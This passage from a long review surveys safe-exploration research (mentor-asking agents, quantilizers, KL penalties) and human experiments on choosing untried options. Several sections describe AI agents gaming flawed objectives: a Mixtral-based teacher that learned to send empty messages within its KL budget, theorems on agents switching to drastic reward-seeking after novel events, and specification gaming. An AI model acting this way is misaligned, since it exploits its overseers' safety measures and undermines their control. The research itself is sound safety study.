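| 47 | Full dose | Age 45, 2 years away | Gives the full dose |
| 47 | Half dose | Age 70, 23 years away | Asks |
| 6 | Full dose | Age 30, 24 years away | Asks |

If the specialist recommends a half dose for the six-year-old, the program can later give a half dose to an eight-year-old without asking. If L is 0.001 per year of age, relying on an answer about a patient 3 years older or younger can lower the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.003.

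The program recognises the child as unfamiliar because its measure of distance includes age, whereas the similarity function fitted to adult records ignored age group. Plaut and colleagues give a subtler example of two X-rays, one showing a 3 mm spot and the other a 3.1 mm spot. These are normally very similar, but if the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, a good measure has to place them far apart. The agent doesn't need to know L or how the measure works, but it needs correct distances. They compare having correct distances to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

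The proof first shows that a standard learner, which normally finds out the right answer after every round, still does well if it asks only in randomly chosen rounds and learns only from those. It then adds the distance rule. Each mistake now adds at most L × ε to the regret for catastrophes, so the total is at most L × ε times the number of mistakes. Finally, the proof shows that if the total regret for catastrophes over T rounds is at most R, the regret in reward is at most (T + 1) × R. Roughly, an agent that leaves the mentor's course can lose at most the reward of every round. If R is 0.02 over 10,000 rounds, the agent loses at most about 200 units of reward out of a possible 10,000.

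Regret and the number of questions both grow at most roughly in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions (the measurements that describe a situation). This is slower than T, so the loss per round and the share of rounds with a question fall towards zero, even if both totals keep rising. The table shows how slowly they fall, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Measurements per situation | Share of rounds after a million rounds | Rounds needed to reach 1 per cent |
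|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

Plaut and colleagues call the growth "only barely sublinear" when n is large. The agent has to cover the whole space with answers. If one answer is good for a tenth of the range of each measurement, the agent needs ten answers for one measurement and ten billion for ten measurements. Starting with a set of past records could reduce this number considerably, since the agent in the theorem begins with no knowledge.

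### Doing better than the advisor

The theorems of Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that the agent will do nearly as well as its mentor. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, had already proved that an agent can do better than the advisor it asks. The proof assumes that the advisor never enters a trap, a situation that permanently reduces the reward the agent can get, and has at least a small chance of choosing the best option in every situation. A specialist who gives the best drug to one patient in 50, and never does lasting harm, would meet both conditions. If the agent delegated every choice to this specialist, no patient would suffer lasting harm, but 49 in 50 would get an inferior drug.

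The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about how the world works and how the advisor chooses. It draws one at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best plan under that hypothesis for a while. Before each step, it checks whether the advisor might take the same step under every hypothesis it still considers. If not, it lets the advisor choose.

For example, suppose the agent plans to give the third drug, but under one of its three remaining hypotheses the specialist would never give it to such a patient, so the agent delegates the decision to the specialist. If the specialist prescribes the third drug, the agent can discard that hypothesis and prescribe the drug itself next time.

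For an agent that plans about h rounds ahead, Kosoy's bound on regret grows as h^(3/4) and the bound on delegations as h^(1/4). When h is 10,000, these factors are 1,000 and 10. But both bounds are also multiplied by the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5, which is 1,000 for 100 hypotheses, so they offer no real assurance at that horizon. Kosoy also assumes finitely many situations. Plaut and colleagues object that an agent could then eventually ask about all of them, whereas no two patients are exactly alike.

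### Imitators that decline to guess

An agent that only imitates a person can be cautious in a similar way. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that keeps a set of plausible models of the person. Its probability of choosing an option is the lowest probability that any of these models gives that option. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the person for help with the remaining probability.

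Suppose one model gives the specialist a probability of 0.7 of choosing the first drug and 0.3 of choosing the second, while another model gives 0.5 to each. The imitator prescribes the first drug with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.3, and asks the specialist with probability 0.2. If any plausible model gives the third drug a probability of zero, the imitator never prescribes it without asking.

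Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. A client quits once the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million models of the travel agent. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked the agent an average of 487 times per run, or for about 4 per cent of the recommendations it had to make, and no client quit.

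In general, they prove that the probability of asking falls towards zero, and that events which would be extremely unlikely with the person in charge stay unlikely with the imitator. The proof requires the person's true policy to be among the imitator's models, which they concede is often unrealistic. The bound on asking is also weak if the true policy starts with a low probability. Making that probability ten times lower loosens the bound about 10,000-fold.

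### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a way to limit risk without asking anyone. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes her "quantilizer", an agent that starts from a base distribution over options, such as how often people choose each one. The agent ranks the options by expected utility, keeps the top share q of the distribution, and picks at random from that share. If q is 0.1, it picks at random from the top 10 per cent of what people do.

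Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the property that makes this safe. If D(a) is the probability of option a in the base distribution, the quantilizer chooses it with probability

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Its choices therefore cause at most 1/q times as much expected harm as choices drawn from the base distribution, and this bound holds for any kind of harm, including kinds the designer never thought of.

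Suppose a designer tells an agent to reduce headaches and forgets to mention side effects. One in 10,000 treatment plans that specialists write causes 1,000 units of harm, and that plan happens to be the best at reducing headaches.

| Who chooses | Highest chance of the harmful plan | Highest expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
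| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| Agent that maximises headache relief | Certain | 1,000 |

A quantilizer doesn't need a default value for an option that nobody has ever chosen, because the base distribution gives that option a probability of zero. MIRI describes the rule as a formal version of satisficing. An ordinary satisficer might get a good enough result by building another agent that maximises, which would bring back the original danger, but a quantilizer will rarely build such an agent if people rarely do.

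The protection weakens when choices repeat. With q at 0.1, each choice can be ten times as likely as it would be for a specialist, so a particular sequence of ten choices can be ten billion times as likely. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. The bound also depends on the base distribution. If one in ten of the specialists' plans were harmful, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 might choose only harmful plans.

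Carey examined how far the guarantee extends when the stated goal is flawed. A quantilizer offers the best guarantee if the goal can overrate options by any amount but underrate them only up to some limit. If both errors can be unlimited, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks. In one, the designer wanted a robot to stay upright and move forward but rewarded it for leaning forward, and an agent that maximised this reward fell over. Quantilizers outperformed the maximisers on all three tasks. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 did much better than pure imitators on the robot task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitators on the other two. One of those was a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey's quantilizers learned from a limited number of human demonstrations, so they only approximated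 the ideal rule.

### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

Developers of language models have used a related method, which can cover a whole sequence of choices at once. They train the model to earn reward but penalise it for departing from a reference policy. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(agent ‖ reference) = Σ P_agent(a) × ln[P_agent(a) / P_reference(a)]

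where a can stand for a single choice or an entire course of action. If the agent always does something that the reference policy does 1 per cent of the time, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 units, called nats. If the reference policy would never do it, the divergence is infinite. A limit on the total therefore rules out anything the reference policy would never do, however many choices the agent makes.

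This is reassuring if the reference policy is a trustworthy person, but in practice it is a model trained to predict what people write. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (RL is reinforcement learning), argue that the protection then fails in new situations. Suppose a specialist would never forge a prescription, but a model imitating the specialist gives forgery a probability of 0.001 because its training data can't rule it out. An agent that forges one prescription in 1,000 matches the imitator and incurs no penalty, although its divergence from the specialist is infinite.

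Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every model of the person that a program could express. As in Cohen and Hutter's safety proof, each model has an altered copy that behaves identically until some event happens for the first time, so earlier evidence can't rule it out. After the event, the copy pursues maximum reward. If the alteration adds 20 bits to the program, the copy has about a millionth of the original's weight. The agent can then switch to seeking near-maximal reward once the event happens, for a total penalty of about 20 bits, or 14 nats, however long it continues. The altered copies made Cohen and Hutter's agent cautious, but here they allow drastic behaviour for only a small penalty.

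More training data hardly helps. The penalty for switching depends on the length of the shortest program that can recognise the event, and new events that are simple to describe keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest first-time event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. A penalty strict enough to stop the agent would therefore have to stay almost as strict after enormous amounts of training.

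### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with the language model Mixtral. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, with a copy of Mixtral as the student. The agent earned more reward when another program rated the student's replies as more positive. Mixtral was also the reference policy, and the agent had a divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

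With a budget of 20 nats, the agent acting as the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then did the same, which the rating program scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. The first few empty messages used much of the agent's budget. Later ones used little of it, because Mixtral had come to predict more of them. With 10 nats, the agent used almost its whole budget on the same strategy and succeeded only some of the time.

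With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can consistently do something that the reference policy would do in about one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence, so the agent was probably further from real teachers than from Mixtral. GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts and preferred the untrained Mixtral teacher to the 10-nat agent 85 per cent of the time and to the 20-nat agent 89 per cent of the time. In longer conversations, the same budget had to cover more text, but the agents were silent for at least as large a share of the time.

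The experiment supports the claim that an agent can, with little penalty, steer an imitator into simple behaviour that people wouldn't show. It doesn't test the claim that the best ways to earn reward are generally simple to describe, and the behaviour it produced, a condescending silence, is far from catastrophic. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that both Mixtral and their training were too weak to produce the failure the theorem describes.

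Their remedy is to use the cautious imitator from 2021 as the reference policy, a new principle they sum up as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The imitator gives each option the lowest probability that any of its plausible models assigns to it. If the person's true policy is one of those models, the imitator never gives an option a higher probability than the person would, so the penalty is at least as strict as one based on the person directly. In the forgery example, the true model gives forgery a probability of zero, so the imitator does too.

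Sometimes every option will be off limits, and the agent will still have to ask for help. No one knows how to compute a good approximation of the cautious imitator for a large language model either. Comparing several trained models might be a start, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models could overlook the same possibility.

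### Limits of the mentor

Ebtekar and Cohen point out that their mentors need to know only one safe action in each situation. In an earlier scheme by Saunders and colleagues, a human overseer had to recognise and block every catastrophic action, which is much harder.

A mentor's time is expensive, and the theorems limit the number of questions without accounting for what each one costs. A hospital might accept a program that asks about half its patients in the first year if specialists would have seen those patients anyway. Timing can be a bigger problem. Plaut and colleagues suggest a backup driver as the mentor of a self-driving car, but a driver who needs several seconds to understand what is happening can't help in an emergency that lasts one second. Plaut and colleagues also recognise that there may be no mentor at all, and suggest that future agents could learn from bad but survivable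 experiences, as people become careful with food after food poisoning.

Mentors also make mistakes, and an agent that matches its mentor will make them too. A specialist with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal error per patient has only a 37 per cent chance of treating 10,000 patients without one, and so does an agent with zero regret. Plaut and colleagues reply that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to give up an application if there is none. Kosoy's theorem is stricter, and doesn't apply if the advisor has any chance of entering a trap.

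The most serious difficulty arises when the option is new to the mentor too. If nobody has ever taken the third drug, the specialist has no results for it either, and has to rely on resemblance, a prior, optimism or pessimism. The specialist has seen many more drugs and will probably do this better than the doctor, but faces the same problem of deciding whether the drug is worth trying before anyone has experience of it. If the specialist always declines, the cautious imitator and the quantilizer will never prescribe the drug, and if the drug is the best one, Kosoy's theorem doesn't apply.

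## How people choose when some options are new to them

Specialists sometimes prescribe drugs that nobody has used before, and most people have taken a new job or ordered from a new restaurant. They must have some way of ranking options they have no record of. Whether case-based decision theory describes how they do this is a separate question from whether they should follow it.

The rule that best explains people's choices may not be the one that earns them the most, as an early experiment shows. In *Experimental evidence on case-based decision theory*, Ossadnik, Wilmsmann and Niemann (2013) had people choose repeatedly in a task with urns that held unknown proportions of coloured and numbered balls. The case-based rule explained their choices significantly better than any of four rivals: choosing the option with the best minimum payoff, choosing the one with the best maximum, weighing the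 minimum against the maximum, and reinforcement learning, in which people tend to repeat choices that have brought good results. But Radoc (2024) notes in *Colour-coded decisions* that the participants who chose by cases earned less than those who used any of the first three rules.

### Thirty markets and four past cases

Grosskopf, Sarin and Watson (2015), in *An Experiment on Case-Based Decision Making*, tested the theory on decisions that people face only once. Each of 133 students played a monopolist in 30 unrelated markets and chose one of four output levels in each. Before each choice, the student saw four past markets, one for each output level, and the profit made in each. Five conditions, such as wind or the number of tourists, described each market. The screen showed these conditions only as coloured symbols, so students could see whether two markets matched on a condition but not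 what the condition was. The similarity of two markets was the share of conditions on which they matched.

The table works through one of the markets. The last column adds an aspiration level equal to the average of the four profits.

| Past market | Profit | Matching conditions | Value at H = 0 | Value at H = 4,020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2,380 | 3 of 5 | 1,428 | −984 |
| Second | 3,880 | 3 of 5 | 2,328 | −84 |
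| Third | 5,580 | 1 of 5 | 1,116 | 312 |
| Fourth | 4,240 | 1 of 5 | 848 | 44 |

With an aspiration level of zero, the case-based rule predicts that students will copy the output of the second market. The rival rule ignores similarity and predicts that they will copy the third market, which is the most profitable. When students learned their profits only at the end, the case-based rule did better than random guessing for 32 of the 33 who could compare markets, and predicted more than half of the choices for 13 of them. The rival rule did better than random guessing for 20 and predicted more than half of the choices for 3. When students saw their profits after each market, the two rules did about equally well.

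These results depend on the aspiration level. In the example, the case-based rule switches to the third market once H rises above 3,030, and then makes the same choice as the rival rule. Grosskopf and colleagues repeated their analysis with H set to the average profit. The case-based rule no longer predicted more than two thirds of any student's choices, and its predictions were often the same as the rival rule's. They concluded that distinguishing between aspiration levels would require a different design.

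The experiment's data also fit a simpler rule, which copies the output from the most similar past market that made a profit. This rule's predictions differ from those of the case-based formula in only three of the 30 markets. The experiment is therefore good evidence that many people use similarity, but weak evidence that they multiply it by payoffs. It provides no evidence about the default value of untried options, because every output level came with one past result.

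### Measuring similarity from choices

Grosskopf and colleagues had to assume a similarity function, but *Making Case-Based Decision Theory Directly Observable* (Bleichrodt, Filko and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to measure one. The researchers asked 53 students in Rotterdam to choose between two gambles on Dutch property prices over the next month. The first paid more the faster house prices rose in South Holland, and the second paid more the faster apartment prices rose in North Brabant. The students saw how fast prices had risen for other kinds of property, and the researchers varied one of these figures until each student switched gambles.

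Suppose a student becomes indifferent if the figure for one property rises by 10 points, or if the figure for another rises by 5 points instead. The second property must then count twice as much as the first. The method works without assuming a formula for similarity, whatever the student already knew about Dutch property.

The students saw no past results for either gamble, so they had to judge both largely by their similarity to the cases they had seen. Good results for houses in North Holland made them favour the South Holland houses, and good results for apartments in Utrecht made them favour the North Brabant apartments about as strongly. The relevance of houses in Limburg was less clear, because Limburg borders North Brabant but the gamble there was on apartments. Results for the Limburg houses typically counted less than half as much as those for the Utrecht apartments.

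The choices violated one requirement of the theory, that each case contribute independently. The Limburg houses counted less towards the North Brabant apartments once the Utrecht apartments were also on the list. With Mary's cars, too, one case could change the relevance of another. In a second experiment, with 23 students and easier comparisons, Bleichrodt and colleagues found no violations, and the share of inconsistent choices fell from 24 to 7 per cent.

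The aspiration level cancels out of the researchers' equations, so they can measure similarity without knowing what return each student would consider satisfactory. But this also means they can't use the method to find the value of an option that resembles nothing in memory.

### When the odds are easier to work out

Gilboa and Schmeidler recommend case-based choice for problems in which the possible states are hard to list. People might also reason from cases in simpler problems, where a Bayesian could calculate the answer. Radoc, Sugden and Turocy tested this in *Correlation neglect and case-based decisions* (2018), using 226 participants and two game boards. Each board had 100 boxes, of which either 10 or 30 were worth £20. Participants saw the contents of five boxes on each board, then named the lowest price at which they would sell the chance to play one of the boards.

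In one version, the two boards had their prizes in the same boxes, so a win on either board was equally good evidence about both. Someone who reasoned from cases and treated the boards as different options would give more weight to wins on the board they had been offered. Among participants who had seen exactly one win, the median price was £4.00 if the win was on the offered board and £3.50 if it was on the other. This difference could easily be due to chance, and the experiment as a whole showed no significant sign of case-based weighting. Radoc and colleagues call this weak evidence against the theory, which seems right because many comparisons involved fewer than ten people.

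In another version, one board always had 30 prizes and the other 10, so a win on one board was evidence that the other had fewer prizes. The prices then followed neither theory. Participants who had seen two wins on the offered board and none on the other asked for a median of £5, while those who had seen the reverse asked for £6. A risk-neutral Bayesian would have valued the two chances at £5.78 and £2.23. Participants also rated their chances of winning on a ten-point scale from "very low" to "very high", and these ratings did move in the right direction, so they seem to have understood the evidence but failed to reflect it in their prices.

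Radoc's later experiment used a similarity cue, colour, that was irrelevant to the outcome. The 176 participants watched ten draws from a bingo cage, five in "blue" rounds and five in "yellow" rounds, and then priced a blue or a yellow ticket for one more draw. All the draws came from the same cage, so a Bayesian would ignore colour. A case-based chooser who paid attention to colour would ask more for a ticket in the colour that had won more often. Participants instead asked more for the colour that had won less often, as though it were due for a win. Neither theory predicts this mistake, known as the gambler's fallacy, although participants did ask for more when they had seen more wins in total.

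The two experiments suggest that people don't fall back on cases whenever a calculation becomes difficult, though a defender of the theory can fairly reply that Gilboa and Schmeidler never intended it for bingo cages. A related experiment by Gary Charness and Dan Levin was more favourable to the theory. Participants drew from one of two urns and then chose an urn for a second draw. In some treatments, a win on the first urn was evidence that the other had become the better choice. Participants tended to stay after a win and switch after a loss, as a case-based chooser would with an aspiration level between the two payoffs.

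### What a fitted aspiration level shows

When researchers cannot observe a person's aspiration level directly, they can look for the level that best reproduces the person's behaviour. Pape and Kurtz (2013), in *Evaluating Case-based Decision Theory*, did this for a classic psychology task. People sort eight objects of differing shape, colour and size into two categories, and learn after each guess whether it was right. The task has six versions of varying difficulty. Pape and Kurtz wrote a program that chooses by the case-based formula, and compared its errors with those of people in two earlier experiments.

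The program matched people best with an aspiration level of 0.80 in one experiment and 0.85 in the other, which the researchers interpret as a target success rate of 80 to 85 per cent. A correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, so at a level of 0.8 each success adds 0.2 to a category's value and each mistake subtracts 0.8. One mistake therefore cancels out four equally relevant successes. If the level were zero, mistakes would not change a category's value.

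The program matched people best when it recalled each past case with a probability of 0.6 or 0.7. With perfect recall, it never made more than ten mistakes, far fewer than people make. It also matched people better when it added up past results than when it averaged them. With averaging, some of the simulated learners put every object in the same category indefinitely, which people don't seem to do.

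The fitted aspiration level of 80 per cent makes sense as a target. Random guessing gets half the answers right, so a level below 50 per cent or above 100 would have counted against the theory. But the data don't determine the level very precisely. In the first experiment, a level of 86 per cent gave slightly smaller errors, although it missed one feature of the human pattern. A version in which the level started at 70 per cent and changed with experience did nearly as well, and matched the order of difficulty better. ALCOVE, a psychological model with no aspiration level, had about a third of the case-based program's squared error in the first experiment and 60 per cent of it in the second. People may behave as if they aspired to 80 per cent without having any such target, and Pape and Kurtz say they don't claim to have uncovered how the mind works.

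In the case-based formula, the aspiration level determines both how successes and failures count and what an untried option is worth. The sorting task has only two categories, and most people will have tried both within a few guesses, so the fit depends almost entirely on how past results count. It provides hardly any evidence about what people expect from a category they have never tried. *Predicting human cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma using case-based decision theory* (Guilfoos and Pape, 2016) has the same limitation. It finds that the theory explains well how cooperation changes over time in a repeated game, but players of that game also have only two options.

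Another approach is to watch where people stop searching. *Enhanced Choice Experiments* (Caplin and Dean, 2010) describes an experiment in which participants chose among amounts of money written as sums, such as "seven plus three minus two". They had two minutes and could change their selection at any time. They were paid whatever they had selected at a random moment, so it was in their interest to select the best amount they had found so far. Nearly all changes were to a larger amount, and many participants stopped once they found one that was good enough.

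This is direct evidence of satisficing, and it lets researchers estimate the threshold. When the researchers repeated the experiment but recorded only final choices, they could no longer recover the thresholds. The thresholds also changed with the number of options and the difficulty of the sums, so a threshold fitted to one task may be wrong for the next. This counts against treating 80 per cent as a general fact about people. An unread sum also differs from an untried option, because participants could work out its value without choosing it.

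### Defaults in models of memory

Cleotilde Gonzalez and colleagues developed instance-based learning, which makes the default value for an untried option explicit. A simulated person values each option at a weighted average of its remembered payoffs, with more weight on recent or frequent ones because they come to mind more easily. An untried option has no payoffs to average, so modellers usually place an invented payoff in memory for each option at the start, often one higher than any real payoff.

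This is again the method of optimistic starting values, except that forgetting replaces the step size. As the invented memories fade, the simulated person comes to rely on real results.

Models that assume a high payoff for untried options often reproduce how people explore at first and then settle down. But the modeller chooses that payoff because it makes the simulated person explore, so a good fit doesn't show that people expect so much from a new option. They might expect an ordinary payoff and try the option out of curiosity, and their choices could look the same.

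### New options that look like old ones

People usually know something about a new option before they try it. In three experiments published in 2020, Hrvoje Stojić and colleagues had participants choose among options whose payoffs depended on visible features. After some practice, participants met new options with new combinations of features. They mostly chose a new option when its features suggested a high payoff, which is strong evidence that they generalised from what they had learned. There was only moderate evidence that they also favoured options with more uncertain payoffs, as an optimistic rule would recommend.

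Eric Schulz and colleagues reported similar behaviour outside the laboratory in 2019, using about 1.6 million orders by some 195,000 customers of an online food delivery service. When customers tried new restaurants, they seemed to generalise from the restaurants' features and to prefer options they were more uncertain about. The sample is far larger than in any of the experiments, and the customers were spending their own money. But the researchers couldn't control what customers knew, so someone who ordered from an unfamiliar restaurant may have been exploring or may have heard about it from a friend.

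Both studies are evidence against giving all new options a single fixed default value, at least when the options have informative features. Their results fit Gilboa and Schmeidler's revised 1997 formula better, although that formula does not include a preference for uncertainty.

### Turning down a chance to learn

In other experiments, people avoided uncertainty even when they could have learned from it. In *Shunning uncertainty*, Trautmann and Zeckhauser (2013) gave 99 students a choice between two bags of poker chips. One held five red and five black chips. The students, blindfolded, filled the other themselves with ten chips from a box of 50 red and 50 black, so they didn't know its mixture. A correct bet on the colour of a chip won €10. With a single bet the two bags are equally good, and 23 per cent of students chose the unknown one.

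Other students made two bets on the same bag, returning the first chip before the second draw. The unknown bag is better in this case because its first chip gives information about the second draw. If the first chip is red, there is a 1 in 10 chance of drawing it again, and if a different chip is drawn, it is red with probability 49/99. The probability that the second chip is red is therefore 0.1 + 0.9 × 49/99, or about 54.5 per cent. Over two bets, the unknown bag is worth €10.45 on average and the known bag €10. With four chips in each bag, the first draw is more informative and the difference grows to about €1.20.

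Only 13 of 33 students chose the unknown bag when it held ten chips, and 10 of 35 when it held four. There was no sign that more students chose it when its advantage was larger. More should have if students understood the advantage but were giving up 45 cents to avoid unknown odds, which might be reasonable. Of the 23 students who chose the unknown bag, nine then bet against what the first chip had shown. Trautmann and Zeckhauser conclude that people often fail to see the opportunity to learn. They also cite a study in which doctors treating depression tended not to respond to changes in patients' symptoms when deciding whether to change the medicine or dose.

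The delivery customers could read a menu and compare it with past meals, while the students had no features to compare and had to work out in advance what they would learn from a draw. People could plausibly be good at the first task and poor at the second. The students also had no more experience of the known bag than of the unknown one, so they may have been avoiding unknown odds rather than novelty.

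A simple preference for the familiar could also keep people away from new options. Gomilsek, Gaissmaier and Hoffmann, in *The role of familiarity and recollection in value-based decisions*, cite experiments in which people chose low-value options they remembered over unfamiliar ones, even when the unfamiliar one was the wiser choice. In their own 2025 study, 49 participants saw line drawings worth between 5 and 50 points, some once and others up to ten times. They then chose between pairs of drawings without seeing the values. Participants rejected low-value drawings they had seen often, and a model based on familiarity alone can't explain consistent choices against familiar drawings.

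The case-based sum can explain this because, at an aspiration level of 25, a drawing worth 5 points scores −20 if it appeared once and −200 if it appeared ten times. Alternatively, participants may have forgotten the drawings they saw only once and assumed a middling value for them. All the drawings in the test had appeared before, so Gomilsek and colleagues can't show how participants would have treated a completely new one.

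### The hot stove effect

People can come to avoid an option after a bad start, even if they never had a low opinion of new things. Because they avoid it, they never find out that the bad start was bad luck. Jerker Denrell and James March named this the "hot stove effect" in 2001, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but won't sit on a cold one either.

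Suppose a diner has a regular restaurant where every meal is worth 5. A new restaurant opens where half the meals are worth 9 and half are worth 3, so it averages 6 and is the better choice. The diner tries it at once and keeps going back unless the average of the meals eaten there falls below 5.

Of 1,000 such diners, about 500 get a poor first meal and never return. The others start with a 9. About 63 of them then have three poor meals in a row, which lowers their average to (9 + 3 + 3 + 3)/4 = 4.5, and they leave too. A few more leave later, after different runs of poor meals. In the long run, about 618 of the 1,000 diners abandon the better restaurant for good, believing that it averages less than 5.

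The errors don't cancel out across diners, because only overestimates get corrected. Someone who starts with a 9 overrates the restaurant but goes back and learns that it's worse, while someone who starts with a 3 underrates it and collects no more evidence. An observer who arrived later would see most diners avoiding a restaurant with variable meals in favour of a steady one, and might conclude that they dislike uncertainty or have a low default value for new places, even though they all tried the new restaurant as soon as it opened.

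The case-based formula produces the same behaviour if the diner's aspiration level is 5 and the diner chooses the new restaurant when there is a tie. If the diner also judges by resemblance, one poor meal will lower the value of similar restaurants the diner has never visited. Evidence that people avoid new options is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers know what happened when those people last tried something similar.

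### Telling a default from a belief

An experiment on the default value would have to vary it while holding similarity fixed, which few existing designs do. Suppose one group of participants has two familiar options that pay 3 and 4, and a third that they have never tried and that resembles neither. For a second group, the familiar options pay 6 and 7. If their aspiration level is 5, participants in the first group would try the third option, and those in the second would stay with a familiar one.

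This alone would not be enough, because a Bayesian who expected a payoff of 5 from anything new might make the same choices. The experiment would also have to vary the number of rounds left. Additional rounds don't change the case-based formula, but they give a Bayesian more reason to explore. Trautmann and Zeckhauser came close to this when they moved from one bet to two. The share of students who chose the unknown bag rose from 23 to 34 per cent, but with 31 students in one group and 68 in the other, the difference could be due to chance.

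Austin and colleagues have run part of such an experiment on language models, forcing the first choice and varying its payoff. The same procedure would be easy to use with people. Adding a short and a long version would help show whether people who switch are disappointed with the option they have or curious about the others.

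## Whether mistakes can be undone

Having more rounds left gives an agent more reason to try something new, but only if it can go back when the new option turns out badly. Suppose an agent has 100 rounds left. A familiar option yields 0.6 every round. An untried option is equally likely to yield 1 every round or 0 every round, so the agent learns which after one try.

In one version of the problem, the agent can return to the familiar option at any time. An agent that tries the new option first earns 100 if it is good and 99 × 0.6 = 59.4 if it is bad, an average of 79.7. In the other version, an agent that takes the new option has to keep it, so it earns 100 or nothing, an average of 50. Staying with the familiar option yields 60 in both versions. If the agent can ask a mentor who knows whether the new option is good, without giving up any earnings, it earns 100 or 60, an average of 80.

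| Agent | With a way back | Without a way back |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist | Tries, 79.7 | Tries, 50 |
| Pessimist | Stays, 60 | Stays, 60 |
| Bayesian | Tries, 79.7 | Stays, 60 |
| Satisficer, aspiration level 0.5 | Stays, 60 | Stays, 60 |
| Satisficer, aspiration level 0.7 | Tries, 79.7 | Tries, 50 |
| Agent that asks a mentor | 80 | 80 |

The optimist values the new option at 1 and the pessimist values it at 0, whether or not there is a way back. The satisficer's aspiration level doesn't depend on this either. Each of these agents therefore does the same thing in both versions, and is right in only one of them. The Bayesian does as well as possible without help in both, but only because it knows which version it faces. (The table assumes that the satisficer averages its past payoffs. If it adds them up instead, it keeps going back to a bad option from time to time and earns somewhat less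 than 79.7.)

Much of the dispute between optimists and pessimists depends on whether the agent can go back after trying the new option. If the agent can, trying is better when the chance that the new option is good exceeds about 1.5 per cent; otherwise, the chance has to exceed 60 per cent. Two people who both put that chance at 30 per cent should therefore make opposite choices if only one of them can go back. The mentor's answer adds 20 to the best the agent could do alone when there is no way back, but only 0.3 when there is.

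### Heaven or hell

The Bayesian relies on a prior. An agent that wants a guarantee without one faces what Plaut and colleagues call the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. For any rule the agent follows, there is an environment where it picks the low-reward action at least half the time. If the rule picks the left-hand action with probability one half or more, that environment has the low reward on the left. Otherwise, it has the low reward on the right.

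In the 100-round problem where the choice can't be undone, an agent that never tries a good option loses 40, and one that immediately takes a bad option loses 60. An agent that takes the option with probability 0.4 loses 24 on average in either case, and no rule has a smaller worst-case loss. With 1,000 rounds, the smallest worst-case loss is 240, so the loss per round stays the same however many rounds there are.

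An agent can avoid a mistake if someone tells it the answer first. *Deep Transformer Q-Networks for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an older test problem called HeavenHell, in which an agent moves around a T-shaped grid. Heaven, worth 1, is at one end of the crossbar, and hell, worth −1, is at the other. A priest at the foot of the T knows which is which. An agent that guesses averages 0, so the best agent first walks away from its goal to consult the priest.

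### Agents that must try everything

Some designers want an agent that will learn to act optimally in any environment. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that such an agent will almost certainly be destroyed or incapacitated. They call an agent asymptotically optimal if, in every environment a computer could simulate, its prospects eventually become as good as its situation at that time allows.

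The theorem by Cohen and colleagues assumes that nothing the agent can do in the true environment brings near-maximal reward forever. Under that assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become permanently out of the agent's reach. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent with abilities like a person's would have to lose many of them before it could no longer destroy itself.

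Suppose the agent has tried some dangerous action nine times and then gives it up. Everything it has seen also fits a world that behaves identically until the tenth try and then gives the maximum reward forever. A computer could simulate that world, so the agent is required to do well there too, which it can do only by trying a tenth time. The same argument applies to every later try. The agent must therefore try, infinitely often, every course of action that a program could specify in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. If one of these actions has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has about 4 chances in 100,000 of surviving 1,000 attempts.

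Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent stays cautious because it takes seriously the possibility that reward will stop after some unprecedented event. An asymptotically optimal agent has to take the opposite possibility just as seriously, however improbable it is. As a child, one author wondered whether jumping from high enough would make it possible to fly, and worried about the opportunity cost of never finding out.

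Thompson sampling and BayesExp, which make a Bayesian agent explore more than its prior recommends, both lead to this result. An ordinary Bayesian agent can avoid it by ceasing to explore. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one option always gives a reward of 1/2, and another gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent starts out thinking there is an even chance that the date will never come. With a discount factor of 0.9, one early try raises its expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. After a failure at step 100, the agent's probability that the date will ever come is only 1 in 103, and it expects to lose more than it gains by trying again. The agent may miss out on the better option forever, but Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, given what happens to agents that never stop exploring.

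### Regret that doesn't count ruin

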